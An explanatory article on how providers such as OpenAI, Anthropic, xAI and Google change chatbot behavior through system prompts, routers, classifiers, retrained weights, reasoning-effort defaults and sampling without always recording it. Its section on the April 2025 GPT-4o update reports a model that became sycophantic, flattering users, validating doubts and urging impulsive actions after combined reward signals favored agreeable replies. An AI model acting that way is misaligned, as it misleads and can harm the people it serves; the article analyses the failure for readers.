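# Changes to chatbot behavior that published prompts and changelogs do not record

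## What determines a chatbot's reply, and what providers publish about it

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It uses a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a continuation. A *provider* is a company that runs a chatbot or serves a model to others. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and xAI makes Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X.

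A chatbot's reply comes from several software components working in sequence, of which the model is only one, and the provider can change almost any of them without changing the chatbot's name. A few providers publish the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a provider or developer places before the user's first message, and many keep a *changelog*, a dated list of updates. A user who notices that a chatbot has become terse or cautious may find no relevant change in either, but a component that these records don't cover may still have changed.

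### From message to reply

Suppose a user has been asking a chatbot about Thai recipes and now types, "What can I make tonight with leftover rice?" The steps below are in a typical order, but the order varies by provider, and smaller services leave some steps out.

The provider may have placed the user's account in an *A/B test* before the message arrives. In such a test, the provider gives randomly chosen users a different version of something and compares the results. This user might be in a group that gets shorter answers, with no sign of it on the screen.

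A *classifier*, a separate model that labels messages or replies, then scores the question for signs of harm. A high score can trigger a block, a warning or a switch to another model. A question about leftover rice passes easily, but requests about computer security may not. The threshold also changes. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document for that family of models, that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. OpenAI concedes that some of this blocking also affects harmless users.

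Next, software called a *router* decides which model answers. It probably sends a cooking question to a fast, cheap one. Users do not always get answers from the model they chose from the menu. According to a March 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, paying users who reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking get answers from GPT-5.4 mini, which users cannot select from the menu.

Software now assembles the *context*, which is all the text that the model receives for this one reply. Models read and write text in *tokens*, words or pieces of words, and a context can hold only so many of them. For the rice question it might contain:

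- the system prompt, with today's date filled in;
- *tool definitions*, text telling the model what an external function such as web search does and when to call it;
- memory, meaning notes from earlier conversations, for instance that the user is allergic to peanuts;
- the history of this conversation, including the Thai recipes. If it has grown too long, the software may drop old messages or apply *compaction*, which replaces the older part with a summary;
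- *injected instructions*, text that the provider adds during a conversation without showing it to the user;
- the eight words that the user just typed.

The model then processes all this using its *weights*, the numbers that are set during training and determine its output for a given input. Its tone, habits and refusals depend largely on *post-training*, the training done after the base model is built, which includes reinforcement learning (training by reward). Further post-training changes the weights, and a provider can serve the new ones under the same model name.

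Developers have more control over which weights they use than users of an app do. Their programs call the model through an *API*, an interface for software, and can often request a *snapshot*, a fixed version of the weights with a name that the provider intends never to reassign. They can instead use an *alias*, a name that the provider may point to different weights over time, such as one ending in "latest". An *endpoint* is one model served by one provider at one API address.

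Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *reasoning effort* setting, also called thinking time, controls how much of this they do. The rice question needs little. In August 2026 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a slider for this setting (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026), but the company still chooses the default, and most people leave defaults alone.

The text itself emerges one token at a time, through *sampling*. The model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

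pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the *temperature*. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 would give them chances of about 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would change the chances to about 88% and 12%. The software draws a token at random according to these chances, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A user can therefore ask the same question twice and get fried rice the first time and rice pudding the second, even if nothing in the system has changed. This makes a single before-and-after comparison very weak evidence of a change.

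Finally, a classifier may check the reply and cut it off or replace it. Some products run this check while the reply is still appearing. The reply about fried rice passes the check.

### Anthropic's published prompts

The system prompt has the best public record of all these parts, and Anthropic's archive is the most useful one. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, went through it in September 2026. He reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) that each model has its own page and that some pages hold several dated prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has its original prompt of October 15, 2025 and a revision of January 18, 2026. A reader can compare the two to see exactly what Anthropic changed while the model's name stayed the same. Willison also built a public repository that makes such comparisons easy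 and checks for new prompts every day.

Anthropic's archive of system prompts covers less than it appears to. On its *System prompts* page, as it stood in late November 2026, the company explains that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses "in some chats with web search turned off", so even a user who has turned off web search cannot tell from the page whether that version is in use. Anthropic does not publish the versions it uses in other chats, including those with web search on, and the updates do not apply to the Claude API. The archive is therefore good evidence of the changes it records, but poor evidence that nothing else changed.

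Willison found a case of this while comparing Claude Fable 5 with Claude Fable 5.1. The published prompt for Fable 5 allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, but the prompt for Fable 5.1 did not include that passage. An automated summary of the differences, which Willison had set up with one of OpenAI's models, listed the old procedure as replaced. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described a different current procedure, in which it tries several times to redirect the user, then gives a warning, then ends the chat. According to Claude's reply, these rules were in a block of text after the core prompt, among other blocks for memory, web search and file creation that depend on which features are on.

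A model's account of its own context is weak evidence because models sometimes invent such text. But this account was specific, and it fits Anthropic's admission that unpublished versions exist. Anyone who compared only the published versions would have concluded that Anthropic had dropped the procedure, when it had apparently moved and rewritten it.

The archive also omits tool definitions, as Willison noted in April 2026. It covers only the Claude apps for web, desktop and phone. In September, Willison regretted that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code, its coding agent, or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work.

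### xAI and OpenAI

xAI began to publish after an embarrassment. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in unprompted replies on X, and the company blamed an unauthorized change. The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* that xAI had put its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and would go on doing so. Among the major companies that The Verge checked, xAI and Anthropic were two of the only ones to have made their prompts public. On xAI's GitHub page the repository, grok-prompts, covers both the chat assistant and the bot that answers on X.

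Two months later, in July, the repository proved to be incomplete. After Grok posted antisemitic replies, xAI quoted a line from the system prompt that it considered partly responsible. Willison searched the history of the published prompts and did not find the line. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate publication.

Willison's April 2026 remark that only Anthropic publishes its prompts is too strong if taken literally. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in an index of software projects, shows that xAI's repository was still public about a year after xAI created it. The remark is easier to defend as a judgment on upkeep, because the July episode gives good reason to doubt that xAI's public files always match what Grok receives.

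OpenAI mostly describes changes to its system prompts without publishing the text. In a release note from January 22, 2026, headed "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 Instant will become more conversational and better at adapting its tone, but does not include the new wording of the prompt. For that, readers turn to outside collections such as *System Prompts Leaks*, which gathers system prompts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. These collections are useful for leads, but without an official text to compare them with, outsiders cannot be sure that they are complete or current.

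OpenAI is more open about Codex, its coding agent. *OpenAI spills technical details about how its AI coding agent works*, an Ars Technica article, points out that developers can read the Codex command-line program's code on GitHub, while OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's code. OpenAI also publishes test results for new models and the Model Spec, a long document on how it intends its models to behave, but the Model Spec does not record what OpenAI sent to a model on a given day.

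Test results cover fewer settings than readers may assume. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 without renaming it, the company also released a safety document, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. It reports safety tests run at the lowest reasoning setting, which OpenAI says reflects the vast majority of use, and capability tests run at the highest. A user who has moved the slider to the middle is using a setting that neither set of tests measured.

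### What OpenAI leaves out of its changelogs

On February 5, 2026, in HellsMaddy's thread *Claude Opus 4.6* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, someone asked whether models get worse under heavy load or in the weeks after launch. The frankest account of the gaps came in a reply from a user named tedsanders, who wrote "I'm from OpenAI". This is evidently Ted Sanders, whom Willison (2025) quoted on the same subject in June 2025 as a research manager at OpenAI.

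Sanders wrote that OpenAI does not change a model's weights or behavior over time in the API. Sanders made an exception for aliases, and allowed for bugs and for tiny numerical differences between batches of requests and types of hardware. In ChatGPT and Codex, however, Sanders wrote that OpenAI might change a tool, update a system prompt, adjust the default thinking time, run an A/B test or ship other updates. The company tries to be transparent in its changelogs, Sanders added, "but to be honest not every small change gets logged here." Sanders denied that OpenAI lowers quality at busy hours or deliberately makes models dumber after launch.

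This is one employee's comment, not company policy, and it gives outsiders no way to verify the denials. The admission is easier to believe because it reflects badly on OpenAI, which had said in 2025 that it would announce even subtle updates. OpenAI's position on the API, at least, has been consistent. When the company cut the price of its o3 model in June 2025, Sanders said that the weights were the same and that a changed model would get a new name, and named chatgpt-4o-latest as the exception. Jason Clinton of Anthropic had made a similar claim in April 2024, in a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced. Responding to complaints about Claude 3, Clinton said that tens of thousands of identical servers load a single model file and never modify it, and that Anthropic had not changed the temperature either.

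Another user in the February thread raised a cut in ChatGPT's thinking time. Sanders confirmed it and wrote that OpenAI had also lowered the Extended setting by accident, and had restored it the day before, after people outside the company pointed it out. OpenAI dates the accidental cut to January 10 and records it in a changelog entry dated February 4, more than three weeks later.

### Coverage by part

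The table below covers the products discussed above (the Claude apps, Grok, ChatGPT and Codex). "Partly" means that at least one provider publishes some of the text or announces some of the changes. No part is rated "fully". Developers who call a snapshot through the API know more about what determines the reply, because they write their own system prompt and tool definitions and decide which earlier messages to send. They still have to trust what the provider says about the weights.

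| Part | Public record | What there is to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment assignment | Not at all | OpenAI acknowledges that it runs tests, but does not list the versions or who gets them |
| Input classifier | Partly | General descriptions of safeguards in OpenAI's system cards |
| Router | Partly | Some fallback and routing rules in OpenAI's release notes |
| System prompt | Partly | One version for each current Claude model; xAI's repository, updated by hand as of July 2025; announcements without the text from OpenAI |
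| Tool definitions | Partly | Public code for the Codex command-line program; nothing in Anthropic's prompt archive |
| Memory | Partly | Announcements of new features; the notes themselves are private to each user |
| Conversation history | Partly | A mention of "improved context window management" in OpenAI's notes on GPT-5.4 Thinking, without the rules |
| Wording of injected instructions | Not at all | Anthropic's archive covers the prompt at the start of a conversation |
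| Weights | Partly | New models and some updates under an unchanged name |
| Reasoning effort | Partly | Some changes to defaults, including the late entry of February 2026 |
| Sampling | Not at all | Only isolated staff remarks, such as Clinton's in 2024 |
| Output classifier | Partly | The same system cards as for the input classifier |

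## New weights under an unchanged model name

A provider can retrain a model and serve the result under the old name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and within a year had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name.

### How a provider refreshes a model

OpenAI gave the fullest public description of the process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after one of these updates went wrong. Post-training starts from a base model, which can continue text but has not learned to act as an assistant. Engineers first apply *supervised fine-tuning*, training the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models.

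*Reinforcement learning* comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, software scores them, and the training process changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*. One might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. In the simplest scheme the total score R is a weighted sum:

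R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

Each r is the score from one signal, and each s is the share the developers give to that signal. OpenAI confirms that the choice of signals and how much each one counts shape the model's behavior, but it does not give the values of s.

One refresh often includes many changes. OpenAI tests small adjustments to the training process separately, then combines them into a single candidate model. It runs offline evaluations on the candidate, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as math and coding. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and others run safety tests. If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test before rolling it out to everyone.

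Developers may receive the new weights through an alias. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI released an improved GPT-4o in ChatGPT and pointed the API name chatgpt-4o-latest at it the same day. The company planned to add the improvements to a dated API model some weeks later.

### Why good changes can combine badly

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can reply with honest criticism or flattery. Using invented numbers, say the main reward signal scores the honest reply 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6. Two teams each develop an extra signal that happens to favor agreeable replies, scoring the honest reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Each extra signal makes up a quarter of the total reward.

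| Signals in use | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| Main signal (75%) and one extra (25%) | 0.775 | 0.675 |
| Main signal (50%) and both extras (25% each) | 0.650 | 0.750 |

Each team tests its own signal and finds that honest answers still score higher than flattering ones. The order reverses only when the two extra signals together exceed 37.5% of the total, and neither does so alone.

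Reinforcement learning can then turn a small lead in score into a large change in behavior. In a common textbook version, full training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(ΔR / β), where ΔR is the difference between their scores and β is a constant that controls how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behavior. If the odds start even and β is 0.05, a lead of 0.1 produces odds of about 7 to 1. In the example, the model would favor honesty by 7 to 1 with either extra signal alone, but flattery by 7 to 1 with both.

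Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten optional changes allow 1,024 of them. Developers therefore depend on tests of the merged model, which can catch only the problems they measure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies.

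The new version was markedly *sycophantic*: it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory increased the effect, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly.

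This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not report an experiment that would settle it, such as repeating the training without the thumbs signal. Outsiders can't run one because they don't have the training data or the reward signals.

Before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the Model Spec discourages such behavior. The company decided to launch on the basis of the good results despite the testers' unease, which it later called "the wrong call."

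The A/B test had a further weakness, which OpenAI does not spell out. The company judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A good result on that measure was therefore likely, and was weak evidence that the replies were good for the people who liked them.

OpenAI's April 25 release note described better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and math, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. Readers could not have predicted from this that the model would flatter users. OpenAI made no other announcement because it expected the update's effect to be fairly subtle. It later conceded that its notes had contained too little information.

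By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began to restore the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. The release notes record the reversal on April 29 but have no separate entry for the system prompt change, which OpenAI described in its longer account on May 2.

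A ChatGPT conversation from that week could therefore have come from at least three versions of GPT-4o: the old weights, the new weights with the original prompt, or the new weights with the emergency prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two people using GPT-4o at the same moment may well have had different versions, so the model name and the date of a conversation are not enough to identify which version produced it.

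### The o4-mini rollback and the notes of 2026

In its May 2 account, OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to include their known limitations. It broke the promise to announce every update within about a month. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI reported that it was rolling back a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that it had deployed less than a week earlier. The release notes contain no entry for the deployment itself, and might never have mentioned the snapshot if OpenAI hadn't needed to roll it back.

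The snapshot was meant to improve the length of the model's responses. OpenAI withdrew it because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags, presumably labels that classifiers attach to possibly harmful text. The note doesn't give the number of flags or describe the flagged text, so readers can't tell whether the model became less safe. If the new replies were longer, the extra text could account for some of the increase. Still, the monitoring quickly caught a kind of change that individual users would have had trouble noticing.

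OpenAI's notes have improved since 2024. In August of that year, the company announced a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, but admitted that it could not say exactly how the replies differed. It wrote that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. In a one-sentence note on GPT-4o mini in November 2024, OpenAI reported that it had updated the model and for whom.

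The 2026 notes on the "Instant" models, ChatGPT's fast models that answer without a long reasoning step, describe at least the direction of each change. On February 10, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 Instant would sound more measured and more reliably put the most important information first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "Not a huge change", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). The change reached many people who had not chosen Instant, because ChatGPT also used that model when its router classified a request as not needing reasoning or when users had run out of credits for heavier models.

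The word "measured" is too vague for a reader to check. The note includes no sample replies and no estimate of how many answers would change, so almost any later impression of the model would fit it. The March 16 note on GPT-5.3 Instant is more useful because OpenAI listed teaser phrases that the model would use less, including "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". A user with saved conversations can count those phrases before and after that date. In the May 28 note on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI promises fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses, which a user can also count.

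Even these better notes cover only what OpenAI meant to change. None of the three reports results on sycophancy, refusals or factual errors, and none lists known limitations. OpenAI had kept that promise at least once, in June 2025, when its note on a new voice mode warned of lower audio quality and stray sounds resembling advertisements. A reader can use a note like the one from March to predict a few of a text model's habits of style, but not to conclude that everything else stayed the same. The case of April 2025 is a reason to doubt that it did.

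### An early study of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known research on this subject. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had openly labeled as different and which developers could choose between. Many readers nevertheless took the paper as proof that OpenAI had secretly made GPT-4 worse.

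In the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all the test numbers were prime. They found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", whatever the number was, so the drop came from a change in the model's default guess. When Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test, accuracy fell less, from 84% to 51%.

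Narayanan and Kapoor also criticized the coding test. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code had dropped from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The test did not measure whether the code inside those marks was correct.

The critics were right that the paper did not show a loss of ability. But the change in behavior was real and mattered to developers, because it would have broken a program that ran GPT-4's output directly as code. Researchers could study the change only because OpenAI still offered the March version under its own name.

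### OpenAI's names

Ted Sanders promised that when the weights of a model in OpenAI's API change, the model gets a new name, except for chatgpt-4o-latest. His reason was commercial: silent changes would be very annoying to API customers (quoted in Willison, 2025). This makes the promise easier to believe, but outsiders would need statistical tests on a model's replies to check it.

OpenAI often changes the weights behind the model names that succeeded chatgpt-4o-latest. It released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on March 3, 2026, and pointed the name at newer weights 13 days later, according to its API *Changelog*. In May, OpenAI introduced chat-latest, a name with no version number. The company warns developers that it will regularly update the model behind this name, and recommends other models for finished products.

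The Model Release Notes for ChatGPT cover only some of the alias updates in this changelog. The updates of February 10, March 16 and May 28 each have a same-day note describing the new style. OpenAI also updated chat-latest on June 24 and August 6, but the Model Release Notes have no entry for either date. The August update probably corresponds to the improved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI announced elsewhere. For the June update, the API changelog records that the weights are new but not how the replies differ.

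OpenAI also changed what the alias chat-latest meant. In June, it referred to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT. In August, it referred to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. A developer who used the name all summer may have ended up with a different type of model, not just a newer version.

A model whose name is outside the "latest" series can also behave differently from one day to the next. On March 13, 2026, OpenAI fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that converts pictures into a form the model can use. Developers who sent images to gpt-5.4 may have received better answers from then on without changing anything. OpenAI logged the fix, but the results of an image-understanding test from early March may no longer apply to gpt-5.4.

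### Anthropic's names and the complaint of May 2026

In May 2026 a complaint circulated that Anthropic had stopped letting developers choose a fixed version of a model. MindTickleBytes' *Yesterday's AI vs. Today's AI?* (2026), an article on a blog with a self-described "AI Reporter", repeated the complaint and attributed it to a Hacker News post. According to the article, Anthropic now used model names without dates and could change the model behind a name at any time. The article ends with a notice that all 14 of its claims had passed a fact-check.

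Anthropic's documentation contradicts the claim that new weights appear under an unchanged model name. *Model IDs and versioning* states that, starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic does not update the snapshot's weights or configuration, and it gives any new version a new name. *Models overview* gives the same rule. Anthropic calls the belief that such names follow the latest version a common misconception.

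The misconception is understandable, because the rule used to be the opposite. For earlier models, the fixed name includes a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, while the short form claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot. Anthropic's 2025 documentation said that it typically moved such aliases within a week of a release, and advised developers to use the dated names in finished products. So claude-sonnet-4-5 can be switched to a newer snapshot while claude-sonnet-4-6 is fixed, though the names have the same form. A developer who had learned the old rule and found no dated name for Sonnet 4.6 could easily conclude that Anthropic no longer offered a fixed version.

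Later releases fit the stated rule. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for autumn 2026 list Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, each under its own name. This does not prove that Anthropic left the older weights unchanged, but the complaint contains no evidence that it changed them.

The promise has two limits. Anthropic eventually retires fixed names. On September 30, 2026, it gave users of the dated Sonnet 4.5 name two months' notice. The promise also excludes the software around the model. Anthropic warns that updates to its router, safety classifiers or sampling can cause minor differences in behavior, and tells developers to suspect these first if a stable model starts to act differently. In November 2026, for instance, Anthropic listed Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both months-old names by then, among the models whose text carries its watermark, a hidden statistical pattern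 that identifies text as machine-written.

### Google's redirected names

Google makes a weaker promise. In its model guide, Google recommends "stable" names for most finished products but says only that stable models "usually don't change." Names ending in "latest" switch to each new release, and Google emails two weeks' notice only if the switch would break existing programs. Google gives at least two weeks' notice before deprecating preview models, which it offers before a stable version is ready.

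On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated two stable models and began routing requests for them to their successors. Requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash go to gemini-3.6-flash. Google had released 3.7 Flash eight weeks earlier, with an introductory price that was to last until the end of December. The API changelog contains no earlier warning for either model.

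Google had presented 3.6 Flash as an answer to complaints that 3.5 Flash was too wordy. A developer whose product used 3.5 Flash, and who did not read the changelog on October 8, might therefore have seen the product's replies become shorter with no change to its code. An error message would have been more disruptive, but the developer would have noticed it. Applications on Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, do get errors when models reach their retirement dates, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*.

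Google has redirected preview names in the same way, including dated ones. On May 6, 2025, it released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and pointed the older name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, at it. Seven weeks later, Google redirected both names to the stable version, so the older name had referred to three different releases despite its fixed date. In March 2026, Google also redirected gemini-3-pro-preview, 11 days after announcing that it would shut the model down.

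In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer reported the first of these redirects after requesting the March 25 preview and receiving an API response labeled with the name of the May 6 preview. Developers who store that label with every reply can detect a redirect as soon as it happens. They can't use it to detect new weights that a provider releases under the same name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

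## Reasoning effort, sampling and serving software

A provider can change a chatbot's replies considerably without retraining the model. The same weights give different answers if the model does less reasoning, if the software picks tokens by a different rule, or if a bug causes errors in the calculations. Developers can't detect these changes from the model label, as they could with Google's redirect, because the label still names the correct model.

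### What more thinking buys

A reasoning model's intermediate steps are useful, though the user never sees most of them. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model can build on a result it wrote down earlier. With more tokens, it can also check an answer, find a mistake and try another approach.

Developers train reasoning models to respond to an effort setting. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), the setting is a line in the system message that sets effort to low, medium or high. The models write more before answering when it is set to high.

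Thinking tokens delay the answer and add a monetary cost proportional to their number. A model that writes N thinking tokens at v tokens per second takes about N / v seconds to start its answer. At 100 tokens per second, 1,000 thinking tokens take 10 seconds and 10,000 take 100 seconds.

The gain in accuracy usually shrinks as effort rises. Tabbit's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 release notes and benchmark results* reproduces OpenAI's launch text for GPT-5.6, which gives results for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks from 55 fields. OpenAI gives two of the scores as leads over Claude Fable 5, so the lower two figures below come from subtraction.

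| Model and setting | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, best result | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 51.9 |
| Claude Fable 5, adaptive reasoning (the model decides how long to think) | 40.5 |

Medium effort scored only 1.7 points lower, so a provider has a good reason to set the default well below the maximum. But that figure is an average. It could reflect slightly worse work on every task, or much worse work on a few of the hardest ones. In the second case, people who mostly bring such tasks to the model would notice a much larger drop than the average suggests.

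The differences in cost are larger. Willison had three GPT-5.6 models draw a pelican riding a bicycle at six effort levels, from "none" to "max". The cheapest drawing, by the small model Luna with no reasoning, cost 0.71 cents. The most expensive, by Sol at maximum effort, cost 48.55 cents, about 68 times as much. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) puts Luna's price at 80% below Sol's, which accounts for a factor of five. The remaining factor of about 14 comes from the amount of text, most of which is probably thinking.

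### OpenAI's cuts of January and February 2026

ChatGPT has had a control for thinking time since September 2025. In January 2026 the levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking were Light, Standard, Extended and Heavy, with Standard as the default. OpenAI then changed three of them within a month.

| Date | Light | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Lowered | Lowered | Lowered by mistake |
| February 3 | No change | Lowered again, slightly | No change |
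| February 4 | No change | No change | Restored |

OpenAI's release notes first mention the January cuts to thinking time in an entry dated February 4, which appears in both the *ChatGPT release notes* and the Model Release Notes. The *ChatGPT release notes* have entries on eight dates after January 10 and before February 4, on subjects such as dictation, age prediction and the Codex app, but none mentions thinking time.

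The notes could even have misled a careful reader. On January 22, OpenAI announced a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant. Someone who noticed in late January that ChatGPT had become hastier and looked for a cause would have found only that announcement as a likely explanation, but it concerned a different model.

OpenAI said it made the deliberate cuts because users prefer faster responses. Ted Sanders added in the February Hacker News thread that saving money was not a goal, and that people, Sanders included, had complained about the waits. This may well be true, though shorter thinking does save OpenAI money and outsiders can't check the motive. A preference for speed is also weak evidence that the shorter setting is better, because people notice a long wait at once but may notice a mistake in the answer much later or not at all.

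The accidental cut was arguably worse, because it affected people who had asked for more thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes Standard as the new default and Extended as the previous default for Plus subscribers. A subscriber who had switched to Extended to keep the old behavior lost some of it on January 10, though the menu still showed "Extended".

The February entry shows that OpenAI reduced Standard's thinking twice, but not by how much. It also does not report that OpenAI restored Standard or Light. OpenAI says in the entry that it periodically adjusts the default based on experiments and will continue to do so.

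On June 10, 2026, OpenAI renamed its reasoning effort settings from Standard to Medium, Extended to High, and Heavy to Extra High, and removed Light. It kept the new labels for GPT-6, but it tunes each model separately and warns that thinking time is not directly comparable across models. "High" therefore does not stand for a fixed amount of thinking, and someone who records only the label cannot tell from it how much thinking the model did.

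Other products have had similar changes. For example, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code in March 2026. Developers who call a model through the API can set an effort level in every request, so they don't have to depend on the default.

### How software picks each token

Temperature, the sampling setting in the formula given earlier, works by stretching or shrinking the gaps between the scores of possible tokens. These scores are called *logits*. With just two tokens, the formula for the first one's probability simplifies to:

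p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂) / T))

In the earlier example, the logits were 2 and 1. Halving the temperature doubled the gap between the scaled logits from 1 to 2, which raised the first token's probability from 73% to 88%. As T approaches 0, that probability approaches 1. Software treats a temperature of 0 as an instruction to always take the highest-scoring token.

These differences add up over a reply. If a reply contained ten such choices, the model would pick the likelier token all ten times in about 4% of replies at a temperature of 1 and in about 28% at 0.5. A provider that lowered the temperature would make its chatbot more repetitive without changing what the model has learned.

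Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases the software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the model has written "Tonight you could make fried" and is choosing the next word:

| Next word | No cutoff | Top-k with k = 2 | Top-p with p = 0.9 |
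|---|---|---|---|
| rice | 50% | 62.5% | 52.6% |
| noodles | 30% | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| eggs | 15% | 0% | 15.8% |
| bananas | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Top-p keeps fewer words when a few of them hold most of the probability. If "rice" had a probability of 97%, top-p at 0.9 would leave only that word, while top-k at 2 would still leave two. Either setting can prevent an occasional absurd word, but can make replies duller if the provider sets it too low.

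The main consumer apps don't let users adjust these settings, and developers have less control than they used to. OpenAI's API accepted custom temperature and top-p values for GPT-4.1, a model without a reasoning step, but rejected them for GPT-5 when that model came out in August 2025. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can set temperature, top-k and top-p themselves. When the provider chooses the values, developers can't directly check whether they have changed. Using a fixed snapshot doesn't rule out such changes either, since Anthropic's promise about snapshots doesn't cover changes to its sampling software.

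### Why identical requests can differ

Rounding often causes a chatbot to give different replies to the same question, even at a temperature of 0, where there is no random draw.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* gives an extreme example. When a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰, it rounds the sum back to 10²⁰ because it has no room for the extra digits. Subtracting 10²⁰ then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

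A language model performs billions of additions for every token. GPUs, the chips that run most models, do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. Engineers long blamed this for variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, says he believed this until a paper of the same name by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offered a better explanation.

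In He's account, the variation comes from other people's requests. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a *batch* and processes them together. For efficiency, the software splits up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. A busier server has larger batches, so it adds the same numbers in a different order and gets slightly different logits. Usually this doesn't change the text. But if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks higher, and everything after that token may differ too.

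*Defeating nondeterminism in LLM inference* tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The researchers prompted it to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds in a speed test that the standard software finished in 26.

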